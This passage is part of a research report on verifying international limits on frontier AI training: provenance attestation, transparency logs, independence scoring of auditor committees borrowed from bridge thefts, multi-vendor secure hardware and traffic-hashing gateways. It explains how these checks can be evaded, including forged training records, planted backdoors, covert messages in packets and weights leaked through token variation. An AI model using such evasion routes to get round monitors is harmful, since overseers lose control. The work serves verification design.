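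If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. That would take a large head start, which quick detection should prevent. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, only slightly better than even. These values are guesses, and real governments may weigh the risks differently.

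A shared vendor weakens this deterrent because one flaw could hide a violation from every auditor. If the violation stayed hidden for a year, the cheater would gain a year's head start before the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie note that the advantage could be even greater where chips enforce the rules automatically, because the other side's chips would still be restricted. A state whose company designed the chips might be the most likely to know of such a flaw.

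In other respects, the AI committee is in as bad a position as a bridge's committee, or a worse one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Most auditors able to judge a frontier training run would have to come from that group, and many would have worked for the developers they inspect. A government choosing auditors for secret projects might narrow the field further, as Shibarium's team did with its validators.

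The developer under inspection also has physical control of the hardware, whereas a bridge thief has to break in. Enclosures, seals and resident inspectors are meant to reduce that control.

The consequences of a false approval may also be permanent. Hackers returned most of the bitcoin they took from Liquid, and a bridge can sometimes repay its users from other funds. If a developer trains a prohibited model and releases its weights, nobody can recall the copies. If the developer keeps the model secret, inspectors may be able to shut down the cluster that trained it, but they would still have to find every copy, and storing a copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. Checks that can stop a prohibited run before it finishes are therefore much more useful than a signature at the end.

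## Proposals for attesting where a model came from

A regulator may have to judge a finished model without having watched its training. The developer might say that the model is a small modification of a permitted one, or that it learned only from licensed text. These are statements about model provenance, and they usually combine three claims that need different evidence:

- This file has not changed since somebody signed it.
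- This file came from this training process.
- That process used only this data and these earlier models.

A signature alone supports only the claim that the file is unchanged. It covers a hash of the model file, so it exposes any later change. Nvidia adopted model signing for its NGC catalogue in July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. But a developer can sign a model that contains a hidden backdoor as easily as a sound one. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a hash authenticates the file but reveals nothing about how the model was produced. To support the other two claims, the signer must have observed the training or have evidence from someone who did.

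### Signed bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials also lists datasets, earlier models and training settings. If the developer writes the list, readers have to trust the developer. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform writes the list instead.

An engineer uploads a model, a dataset and settings, but cannot run custom code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and hashes the input and output files. It then signs a record of the training step and a bill of materials that refers to that record. A buyer checks the signatures with the platform's public key and compares the hashes with the files received. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

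If the platform is honest, its bill is evidence of which process produced the model, but weaker evidence about the dataset and starting model used. The bill identifies the dataset, but the platform does not detect poisoned data in a valid format. It also does not trace the starting model that the engineer uploaded, because Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking one model's bill to another's for future work. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks.

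The platform signs every record with a single key pair. An attacker or insider who held the private key could:

- certify a model that the platform never trained
- list a clean dataset for a model that learned from a different one
- name a false starting model
- invent test results, or claim that the training software had no known vulnerabilities
- give two regulators different bills for the same model.

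The key would not help the attacker make an altered model match the hash in an earlier bill. But once the theft became known, buyers would have reason to doubt any customer's bill unless evidence from outside the platform showed that it predated the theft.

Suppose seven auditors countersign each bill, including a forged one. They check the platform's signature and hash the model, and everything matches because the forger made sure it would. Their signatures show that the bill existed when they signed it, but add no new evidence about the training. KelpDAO's bridge had the same problem when several signing keys depended on two altered nodes. Countersigning would be much more useful if each auditor had separate evidence, such as a replay of part of the training.

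Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest storing the key in a hardware security module, which signs records without releasing the key. This makes the key harder to copy, but an insider who controls what the platform sends to the module could still get a false bill signed. They also suggest giving each approved organisation its own key. A stolen key would then cast doubt on fewer bills, but an organisation could more easily lie about its own models.

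### Why auditors cannot rebuild the model and compare

Auditors can sometimes check ordinary software through a reproducible build, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this does not work for trained models. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a total. A computer that kept three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and the small rounding differences compound over millions of training steps.

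Two honest runs can therefore produce different models. If an attacker secretly broke into a training cluster and planted a backdoor, an auditor who repeated the training would get a different hash. But the hashes would probably have differed without the attack too, so the mismatch would not reveal it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that signed records do not solve this problem, because the records move trust from the model to whoever attests to its training.

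They call training inherently non-reproducible, which is too strong for small runs. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, repeated the start of a 100-million-parameter model's training run on the same hardware and got identical results. Different hardware can also produce identical results if the developer records how each calculation was rounded, but *OVIG* estimates that these records take over 1,100 times as much storage as its own method. To repeat a frontier model's training, the auditor would also need thousands of chips for months.

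Cesarano and Monperrus recommend separating training from the steps that give identical results when repeated, such as cleaning the data and converting the finished model to another format. Auditors could check those steps by comparing hashes and would need other evidence only for the training.

A model's origin is harder to attest when it was built from earlier models. A developer can merge several models into one, or use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another model's answers. Cesarano and Monperrus say existing attestation formats cannot properly represent such mixed ancestry. The practical consequences became clear in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible,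 but no software connected the dataset to all the models derived from it.

### Training Witnesses, step by step

Liu and Sharma published their method in September 2026. It lets a verifier check a training run without repeating it. Their "witness" is a public record that a special program writes while the developer trains the model:

1. Before training, the recording program hashes the starting weights, the state of the optimiser and the code that performs each update. A long-lived root key signs this opening entry.
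2. At each step, the program hashes the batch of training data. It also takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the update.
3. A random number derived from these hashes decides whether to check the step, which happened for 1% of steps in the tests. The developer has to commit to the result before learning whether a check will follow.
4. If the step is chosen, the program repeats the update and compares the results.
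5. The program signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and includes a hash of the previous entry. Removing or replacing an entry would break the chain.

Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a small set of fixed random vectors and hashes the result. With ten vectors, a change would have to alter at least 11 weights in the same row to leave the hash the same.

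The public record contains the hashes, fingerprints, signatures and results of the repeated steps, but not the training data or code. It also contains hashes of short passages, so someone with a suspect text can search for it. The verifier, who needs a copy of the starting model, makes five checks:

- The root key signed the opening entry, and the recording program is a known version.
- The finished model matches a saved model in the record.
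- The repeated steps used the update code that the developer declared.
- The chain is unbroken, and each step starts where the previous one ended.
- The random numbers selected the right steps, and the repeated results matched.

All five checks depend on the component that creates the signatures. In the version Liu and Sharma tested, that component is a deliberately obscured program with its secrets hidden inside, running on the developer's own machines. They assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. A developer who extracted its secrets could write a convincing record of training that never happened, and every verifier would accept it.

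To test this assumption, Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not carry out a full professional audit, and a state could spend months on the same task. Their design also allows cryptographic proofs of correct execution in place of the obscured program, which they chose for speed.

The reported overhead is low. Training a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1% of steps checked, the method caught almost every data substitution large enough to poison a model, and the results closely matched the theory. If each false step has an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of catching at least one is 63% for 100 false steps and 99.3% for 500. A developer could keep restarting until no check landed on a false step, so the verifier must count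 abandoned runs as failures.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against a developer who edits the weights directly in a pattern that the fingerprint misses. If the optimiser's state also looks correct, the check compares only one randomly chosen weight. If the edit changes one million weights out of a billion, checking that step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The program checks only 1% of steps, so the overall chance is 1 in 100,000. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise such edits on a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint caught all of them. The evidence for protection against this attack therefore comes more from experiments with a small model than from the proof.

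The record is also incomplete evidence of what went into the model. A translation or paraphrase of a banned text would have a different hash from the original. If the developer trained on answers written by a prohibited model, the record would include hashes of those answers but would not show which model wrote them. Liu and Sharma also make no claim about the starting model, so a developer could begin with a prohibited model and keep an accurate record of everything that followed.

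### Replay with a margin for rounding

*OVIG* describes a scheme for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. A committee replays part of the run but does not require identical results. Before the job starts, honest test runs on different GPUs show how much rounding alone changes the results, and the committee accepts differences up to three times as large.

The committee compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. It looks at the whole range of differences because a single overall figure could hide a large change to a few weights.

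The researchers calibrated the method on nine types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD. They then tested four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision and altering the input data. *OVIG* caught every case. In a harder test, an attacker who knew the tolerance tried to change 100 chosen predictions of a language model. Without verification, the attacker succeeded on 86% of them, but on none when forced to stay within the tolerance.

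Ordinary performance tests would be a poor substitute. In another experiment, an attack on an image classifier changed all ten targeted predictions but lowered its accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Honest work failed the check less than 0.5% of the time under fixed settings, and at most 1.1% of the time when the researchers reused a tolerance on a different dataset or set-up. Verification added 14.3% to the computation required when a committee of five replayed 5% of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps.

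The perfect detection results apply only to intervals that the committee replays. In the image classifier experiment, the attacker manipulated 100 steps for each target. If those steps were consecutive, they could fit inside one interval, and a 5% audit would have a 1 in 20 chance of selecting it. *OVIG* therefore also requires a deposit, which the company loses if it gets caught. The deposit may deter a contractor, but it probably wouldn't deter a state.

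The cost figures come from training about 25 million weights in a four-billion-parameter model, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a frontier run. The committee must also have access to the training data. Its members all use the same tolerance, so setting it too loosely would mislead them all, even if they replayed the run on different brands of chip.

| Evidence | File unchanged | Training process | Data and earlier models |
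|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the file | Yes | No | No |
| AIBoMGen | Yes | Yes, if the platform is honest and its key is safe | Identifies the uploaded files, but not their quality or origin |
| Training Witnesses | Yes | Yes, if the recording program is secure | Finds exact passages, but takes the starting model as given |
| *OVIG* | Yes | For replayed intervals, if most of the committee is honest | Fixes the data in advance, but takes the starting model as given |

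### Public logs and what their witnesses check

Forged or conflicting records are easier to notice if everyone has to publish them in the same place. The web already does this with certificates, which companies called certificate authorities issue to vouch for the keys that websites use. Valsorda, a designer of log software, explains that the authorities must submit each certificate to two public logs run by third parties. A log's operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to have receipts from two different log operators (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Valsorda thinks there are too few independent operators.

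Sigstore, a service for signing software, runs a similar log called Rekor. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts developers to new signatures on their packages. A developer who sees a release they did not make can conclude that somebody has broken into their release process.

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding Sigstore and Rekor to their platform. If buyers rejected any bill of materials that was not in Rekor's log, a thief with the platform's key would have to publish each forgery where the platform's staff could see it. This would help against an outsider, but if the staff themselves forged the bill, nobody else would know it was false.

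The log's operator might also cheat by showing different versions to different readers. Independent servers called witnesses (unrelated to the records Liu and Sharma call witnesses) guard against this. Each server stores the last version of the log it signed and signs a new version only if that version contains everything in the old one. If readers require signatures from several witnesses, the operator will struggle to show rival states different histories.

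These witnesses do not check whether the entries are true. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. If a training platform publishes a false bill, a hundred witnesses can confirm that everybody sees the same bill and that nobody has altered it since, but the bill is still false. The log does commit the platform to its account before investigators find other evidence, which makes a later contradiction harder to explain away.

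### Hardware and software that the witnesses share

Witnesses in current networks have much in common. The most developed network described by transparency.dev has 15 ArmoredWitness devices, kept by trusted individuals in different places. All 15 share a hardware design and software base, and TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network. According to a January 2025 message on the mailing list for Sigsum, another logging project, Google's staff choose the custodians and control the software updates. A bad update could therefore affect every device. The software is open and reproducible, so outsiders could detect a secret change, but they might still miss an accidental bug.

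Other operators add some variety, though mostly in services that are not yet ready for full use:

- IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists testing and staging witnesses that run OmniWitness, the software on which ArmoredWitness is based. Its production witness has no launch date.
- Google runs its own witnesses on Google Cloud and is still preparing one for production.
- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test service from the developers of Sunlight, a separate program for running logs.

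All three use lists from witness-network.org to decide which logs to watch, so an error in those lists could affect all of them. Sigsum's first production policy relies on three other witnesses, one each run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, according to Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum*. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad also run the policy's two logs, so Tillitis is the only witness operator without a log in the policy.

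Software signing has been slow to add this protection. Sigstore said in *Rekor v2 GA* that the new version of its log would include witnessing, but it has since decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future.

Shared log software has already caused at least one failure. IPng Networks retired part of a log because of a bug in TesseraCT, a program that TrustFabric develops. IPng also runs logs on Sunlight, which gives it some protection against a flaw in either program.

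A bug in the witnesses' shared software could deceive readers only if a log operator also presented conflicting versions of the log. This requirement offers less protection when one organisation controls both the log and its witnesses. If TrustFabric ran a log whose only witnesses were the 15 ArmoredWitness devices, the same team would control the log and the updates to every witness.

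## Designs meant to survive a compromised vendor, and how they have been tested

The number of witnesses or signers is a poor guide to how many independent checks a committee has. A designer needs a way to measure independence and a reason to believe that a more diverse committee would withstand an attack.

### Scoring a committee on its weakest point

Ahmadvand and colleagues include a test of independence in their scoring method for bridges. It compares a bridge's verifiers on four axes:

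- the organisation that runs each verifier
- the infrastructure account, such as a cloud account, that it runs in
- the upstream provider that supplies its data
- the client software that it uses to read the source chain.

The worst axis decides the score, so having many owners cannot make up for a shared cloud account. A committee scores 5 if its members all differ on all four axes, and 3 if a majority is independent on the worst axis. It scores 2 if a majority shares one axis, and 1 if a majority shares two or more. An assessor may use blockchain data or the operators' own statements, but not a third party's list of supposedly independent verifiers. If the assessor can't establish who the verifiers are, the score is 2.

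The table below applies the test to a hypothetical committee of seven AI auditors, five of whom must sign. Their upstream provider is whoever supplies the evidence of computing use, and their client software is the program that adds it up.

| Member | Infrastructure account | Source of evidence | Counting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate A | Own | Own power meters | Own |
| Inspectorate B | Own | Own power meters | Own |
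| Audit firm C | Shared account | Chip maker's reports | Program P |
| Audit firm D | Shared account | Chip maker's reports | Program P |
| Audit firm E | Own | Chip maker's reports | Program P |
| Audit firm F | Own | Chip maker's reports | Program P |
| Audit firm G | Own | Chip maker's reports | Own |

All seven committee members are separate organisations, but five rely on the same chip maker and four use the same program. A majority therefore shares a dependency on each of these two axes, and the committee scores 1. The chip maker alone could cause a false approval, because the five members that trust its reports have enough signatures to approve.

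If firm F writes its own program, only three members share program P, and the score rises to 2. If firms F and G also install their own meters, only three members rely on the chip maker, and the score rises to 3. A score of 5 would require seven unrelated sources of evidence, which a real committee would struggle to find.

The score leaves out how the overlaps combine. After these changes, firms C, D and E share both a chip maker and a program, so an attacker who compromises both suppliers still has only three signatures. If C, D and E instead shared a program while F and G shared a cloud account, the score would still be 3, but two break-ins would give the attacker all five signatures. Listing the sets of members that may fail together would show the difference. The four axes also omit who pays the members, which was enough to bias Gujarat's pollution auditors.

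Ahmadvand and colleagues tested their scoring method on the same thefts they used to build it, and they acknowledge that it can describe known failures but may not predict new ones. For 21 of the 29 set-up failures in their catalogue, blockchain data from before the theft showed the weakness. The other eight, including the keys that Mixin and AFX each held in one place, were not visible on the blockchain. An AI committee would have no public blockchain to inspect, so almost all of its set-up weaknesses would be hidden from assessors in the same way.

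### Rules that require different suppliers

In the KelpDAO theft, the LayerZero Labs DVN was the only verifier. Its signing service now refuses to sign if an application requires no other DVN. The service also signs only when several RPC sources agree, and LayerZero Labs draws those sources from internal and outside providers and from different hosting environments and regions. In May 2026 the company was developing a second client program and planned to require both programs to attest to every message. It also promised to raise the default for all applications to three required DVNs.

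An attacker who repeated the April method should now fail, because the company's signature alone is no longer enough and two altered nodes can no longer outvote or replace the outside providers. However, LayerZero Labs reported no tests of the new rules. A bug in one client program may not affect the other, but one company will write and run both, so a corrupt administrator might reach both. The refusal rule also counts DVNs without checking that their data sources are separate. LayerZero Labs plans to help other operators set up their infrastructure and to develop new client programs for them. This could improve weak DVNs, but it could also make LayerZero Labs a supplier to the verifiers that are supposed to check it.

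Other designs require different brands of trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Proof of Trusted Execution* (2025), Habib, Mazzeo and colleagues propose a blockchain that accepts a new block of transactions only with attestations from at least three TEE families, such as Intel TDX, AMD SEV and Amazon's Nitro. A public random number selects a brand and then a machine of that brand, which runs the transactions and signs the result. Machines of other brands then confirm it. An attacker who can forge attestations from two vendors should still lack the third that a block needs.

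That protection depends on how much work the confirming machines repeat, which the paper describes inconsistently. In one passage, every machine runs all the transactions, while in another, the later machines repeat only a final verification step. If they only check the first machine's report, an attacker who forges that report could get two honest machines to confirm a false block, just as someone who forges a bill of materials could get seven honest auditors to countersign it.

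Habib and colleagues tested the system's speed but did not try to attack it. They ran up to 225 validators on three machines in one zone of Microsoft's cloud, with Arm's TEE emulated in software. Blocks took less than 150 milliseconds to commit, compared with about 380 to 450 for ordinary Ethereum software on the same set-up. Every machine runs the same program, so a bug like the one at Liquid would affect all three brands. The rule also does not require different cloud companies, so one company's staff could have physical access to every machine.

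*Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who break different brands of machine at different times. Its system, TeeDAO, splits a secret into shares, one for each machine. Under the two-thirds rule, a committee of four machines can tolerate one compromised machine, and a committee of seven can tolerate two. When a manufacturer announces that a product is vulnerable, the other members vote to remove the affected machines and then replace all the remaining shares, so that any shares an attacker stole earlier become useless.

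TeeDAO assumes that flaws in different TEE types are uncorrelated. To support this, Xu and colleagues cite past attacks in which Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV mostly failed in different ways. The Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks count against the assumption because both exploited a weakness in memory encryption that Intel and AMD share.

The mixed committees in the TeeDAO tests would not have survived a failure by Intel, which supplied three of the four machines in the smaller committee and five of the seven in the larger. The committee of four had two machines with Intel TDX, one with Intel SGX, and one with CSV from the chip maker Hygon. A flaw in TDX alone would have compromised two machines, one more than the committee could tolerate. This weakness did not affect the results, since the tests measured only speed, and the committee of four handled about 25,000 writes a second. To survive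 the loss of any one vendor, such a committee would need at least four vendors, for the same reason that the nine-member committee needed a fourth.

TeeDAO also cannot remove a machine for an undisclosed flaw. Xu and colleagues assume that vendors eventually publish vulnerabilities, but a state that found one and planned to use it to cheat on an AI agreement would keep it secret.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's system of certificates for the processors that an organisation manages, checks Intel, AMD and Arm processors in the same way and lets the organisation revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker. It does not mix vendors within a committee. Sakurai tested only how long each operation takes, again with Arm's TEE emulated. The argument that an attacker cannot pass off a report from another machine rests on the design and was not tested with an attack. If one inspectorate certified every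 machine on a committee, anyone who stole its root key could make a machine of any brand, anywhere in the world, appear to be under the inspectorate's guard.

| Design | What it requires | What the tests covered | A shared flaw that could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerZero Labs | A second DVN and several data sources | None reported | Software or data that the DVNs have in common |
| Habib and colleagues | Three TEE families for each block | Speed, on three machines | A bug in the program that every machine runs |
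| Xu and colleagues | A mix of TEE types, with vulnerable machines removed | Speed, with two chip makers | An undisclosed flaw in one maker's products |
| Sakurai | A certificate from the organisation that manages the machine | Speed | Theft of that organisation's root key |

The three TEE papers are good evidence that mixing vendors is practical for committees, but much weaker evidence that it works against a capable attacker, because none of them tested an attempt to compromise several vendors in one campaign.

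### Checkers that each side builds for itself

Even with four brands of chip on a committee, each rival state would still have to rely on hardware made by others. Cankaya's working paper instead treats a chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state that relies on it made and assembled it at home. Each side would therefore build its own small checking devices and run them on the same data. The only parts both sides would have to trust are analogue ones, such as optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two parties can read the same signal. A splitter runs no program, so inspectors can examine it much more easily than a processor.

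*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the idea to its gateway, the device that hashes traffic at the edge of a data centre. The gateway has to protect each side from the other. The developer might hide messages in the outgoing traffic, and the verifier's equipment might leak the developer's secrets. An outgoing packet of data goes through these steps:

1. Parts of a packet's header, such as the port number, can take many values, so a developer could use them to carry a hidden message. A device called an active warden overwrites them with random numbers.
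2. The two sides produce those random numbers together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device then combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the developer chose 1011 and the verifier chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control it.
3. The warden releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
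4. The verifier's processor hashes the packet's contents and sends out only the hash. A splitter gives the developer a copy of that signal, so the developer can check that nothing else is leaving.
5. A device belonging to the developer adjusts the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is hiding a message there. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device has not changed them.

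To check a hash later, the verifier can require the developer to send the data behind it to a secure facility.

With this design, two states that have their own chip industries don't need a vendor they both trust. FlexHEG's paired processors rely on a similar principle, but they have to go inside the AI chip's enclosure, while the gateway could be fitted to existing data centres. A country that cannot make its own chips would have to get a checker from an ally. If ten countries got theirs from the same ally, their ten approvals would depend on one supplier again.

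The gateway checks what leaves the data centre, to keep the results of a prohibited job from getting out unnoticed. It does not stop a developer from running the job inside. It also leaves a large gap, because an AI model's answers vary slightly due to rounding, and a developer can use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second, enough to get a model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, out in about 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the developer controls every answer. Software that produces identical answers on every run would close most of the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models.

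The researchers have specified the gateway but have not yet shown it working in a data centre. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have already built wardens that rewrite packets at the full speed of such a link. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so the lack of a working example is due more to the newness of the field than to the difficulty of building one.

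### How many records to check

Nobody can recheck everything that a large cluster does, so both designs rely on random samples. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that all the checked records are genuine is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the chance of catching the developer is about 96%. The same 3,200 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million, which makes sampling attractive for large clusters.

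The share of records that are false matters much more. To have the same 96% chance of finding a false record when only 0.01% are false, the verifier must check about 32,000 records. If a developer needs one false record among a million, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well for violations that take a lot of computing, such as a secret training run, but poorly for a single forbidden use of a permitted model.

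The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises a false record when it checks one. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the checking software hides every false record, the overall chance of detection falls from 96% to 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%. Checking more records cannot raise it above 95%. Cankaya therefore wants several different devices to repeat each check and compare their results.

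### Disputes, false alarms and guards

Requiring several independent parties to agree also lets any one of them block approval. If a LayerZero application requires three DVNs that are each available 99% of the time, and their outages are independent, all three are available 97% of the time. The bridge would be blocked for about 11 days a year, compared with fewer than four for a single DVN.

Blocking a message on a bridge usually delays a transfer, but an AI agreement would need a rule for what happens to the cluster while the two sides' checkers disagree. A dishonest developer benefits from causing disputes if training continues, while a dishonest verifier can hold back a rival by disputing good results if training stops. The states could limit what either gains by letting the cluster run for a fixed number of days while they investigate.

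Ordinary faults make such disputes more likely. Suppose 0.1% of honest records fail their check because of hardware errors. By the same formula used for catching a cheater, an honest developer would have a 96% chance of at least one failure in 3,200 checks. Treating any failure as a violation would therefore mean accusing nearly every honest developer.

Counting failures helps distinguish error from falsification when there are enough checks. In 3,200 checks, an honest developer would have about three failures on average, and one who also falsified 0.1% of the records would have about six, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. In 32,000 checks, the averages would be 32 and 64, and chance would rarely make one look like the other. Cankaya says the states must test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on a procedure for attributing each failure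 to error or malice. The working paper does not yet contain that procedure, and Cankaya asks experts to suggest one.

These designs also rely on guards for much of the security that chips would otherwise provide. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, the devices they touch, the monitoring cables, the outer perimeter, and any unusual radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would examine the splitters and other analogue parts at random. An attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the whole system, but would still have to get past every layer at the real site unnoticed. To guard against bribed or planted inspectors, the developer could insist on teams from different backgrounds whose members watch one another.

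Cankaya wants all this to cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These are goals for a design that exists only on paper, and guards at hundreds of sites could be the expensive part.

### Limiting what a false statement can cost

Some controls limit the damage from the occasional false statement that gets through. Ahmadvand and colleagues replayed past bridge thefts in a computer model to test three of these controls: the rate limit, the emergency stop, and a 48-hour delay before any important change, such as a new list of signers, takes effect.

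With a rate limit and a stop, the loss cannot exceed the smaller of these two amounts:

- the total value at risk
- starting allowance + refill rate × time until the stop.

For each theft, the researchers recorded who held which keys, what a release required and how the attacker met that requirement. They then used a program called PRISM to calculate how much the attacker could have taken under different controls. In the model, every bridge has an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and somebody stops the bridge after one hour.

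| Controls in the model | Loss across 65 incidents |
|---|---|
| None (the reported losses) | $3.52 billion |
| Rate limit and emergency stop | $123 million |
| Rate limit, stop and 48-hour delay | $120 million |
| All three, plus preventive checks against set-up failures | $33 million |

Prevention accounts for the last drop, from $120 million to $33 million. In that row, the model assumes that measures such as independent verifiers and better key control work perfectly, so 28 of the 29 set-up failures cause no losses. Almost all of the remaining $33 million comes from 36 code bugs, to which the model applies only the three limits.

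The $120 million figure also suggests that limits are easy to bypass. If a cap of about $1.04 million had applied to all 65 incidents, the total would have been at most $68 million. Some of the money must have escaped the cap, presumably through routes outside the bridge's own contracts, where the model sets no limits.

The results depend heavily on the assumed settings. If the stop comes after a day instead of an hour, the $33 million becomes about $60 million. If the allowance is also $5 million instead of $1 million, the figure rises to about $196 million. The researchers' own scoring method is more lenient than their model, because it gives full marks to a bridge that lets 5% of its assets leave in a day. For a bridge with $600 million, that is $30 million, while the model allows $2 million. Under the model's limit, an honest user who wanted to withdraw $10 million would have to wait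 nine days, even if nobody else was using the bridge.

An hour is an optimistic estimate for a stop, since Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft. Even with that delay, the model's rate limit would have held the loss to about $7 million instead of $540 million. Rate limits therefore seem valuable even when operators are slow to react, provided the attacker cannot remove the limits.

The 48-hour delay saves only $3 million in the model, because the other two controls already cap most of the losses. It may be worth more in practice, where stops are slower. In four of the seven incidents with known timing, the attacker emptied the bridge within an hour of changing its settings. At the company DIMO, it took 24 seconds. No human could respond to an alert that quickly, but a two-day wait would give defenders time to cancel the change.

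Two reviewers who had read only the accounts of the thefts agreed with the model on 20 of the 22 thefts they checked. That supports the researchers' description of each attack, but it can't show what the attackers would have done under different controls. Some would probably have looked for another way in.

### Limits and stops for a training run

An AI agreement could copy the rate limit by approving computing in instalments. For a run on 20,000 chips for 120 days, a committee could approve one week, or 3.36 million chip-hours, at a time. A deceived committee will keep approving, so the damage is not limited to one week. If the committee discovers the deception after 30 days and the chips stop only when their current approval expires, the developer gets up to 37 days of computing, almost a third of the run.

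The partly trained model a developer keeps after a stop is also harder to value than stolen tokens. It may already be useful a third of the way through training, and the developer can continue training it from a saved snapshot on other chips. A stop would work much better if inspectors secured the snapshots as well as the cluster.

The network connections out of a data centre are a closer parallel to a bridge, because the model's weights are the asset and the cables are the way out. If a cluster used only for training could send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 100 days. Such a cap would be much harder to impose on a cluster that answers customers' requests, since its normal traffic is large. The cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the data centre would still need guards.

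An emergency stop delays an honest developer but doesn't destroy the model, because training can resume from the last snapshot. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 20,000 chips for a day costs $960,000. That loss is minor compared with letting a prohibited model be trained, though a developer in a close race may worry more about the lost day than the money. Ahmadvand and colleagues advise bridge operators to separate the keys that stop a bridge from those that move its assets. Likewise, whoever can halt a training run should not need the cooperation of those who approve it. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the approvals could also prevent the stop.

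Delayed changes would probably transfer best to an AI agreement. The agreement could require 48 hours' notice before anyone replaced an auditor, lowered the threshold, or installed new software on the monitoring devices, so that every party had time to examine the change and object. However, an urgent security fix would also have to wait, leaving a known flaw open for two days. The states could allow faster fixes if both sides approved them, but that exception would need as much protection as the delay itself.

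### Replacing the signers with a proof

A bridge that uses a light client doesn't need a committee. Each block has a short header containing one hash that summarises all the transactions in the block. To show that Alice's deposit is one of 1,024 transactions, somebody sends the light client the deposit and ten other hashes. The light client combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the hash in the header. It also checks that the source chain's validators accepted that header.

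A server that supplies this evidence can withhold it but should not be able to forge it. Altered RPC nodes like those in the KelpDAO theft could then delay a transfer but not cause a false release. The bridge still relies on the source chain's validators, but users of that chain already rely on them too.

Checking many signatures on another blockchain can be expensive. To reduce the work, one computer can check them all and produce a short zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules. The receiving contract then checks only the proof. These proofs are called zero-knowledge because they need not reveal the data behind them.

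Both methods remove the committee, but their users still share other points of failure. A bug in the program that checks the proofs could let false ones through, as happened when Binance's bridge accepted a manipulated proof. A mathematical discovery could also break the cryptography behind every proof of a given type. Ahmadvand and colleagues studied whether a bridge could still be stopped if AI helped to break one of its cryptographic assumptions. In 12 cases, their AI agent found five weaknesses that operators could fix, such as an emergency pause that the holder of a single key could lift. Their scoring method does not cover light-client bridges, so it can't be used to compare how safe the two approaches have been.

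A training run has no public record for a light client to read, so a proof would have to cover the training itself. The developer would publish hashes of the starting model and the data, then prove that the stated calculations produce the finished model from that starting model and data. A false calculation would not produce a valid proof on any brand of chip. The rival state would not have to trust the chip maker, the cloud company or the auditors about the calculations, and the developer would not have to reveal the data.

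Such proofs do not yet seem practical for frontier models, judging by the choices of people who design verification systems. Cankaya prefers to repeat calculations in a sealed facility and keeps the proofs as a backup, to be adopted if they mature. Liu and Sharma also decided against cryptographic proofs because they wanted a faster method, even though they tested theirs only on small models.

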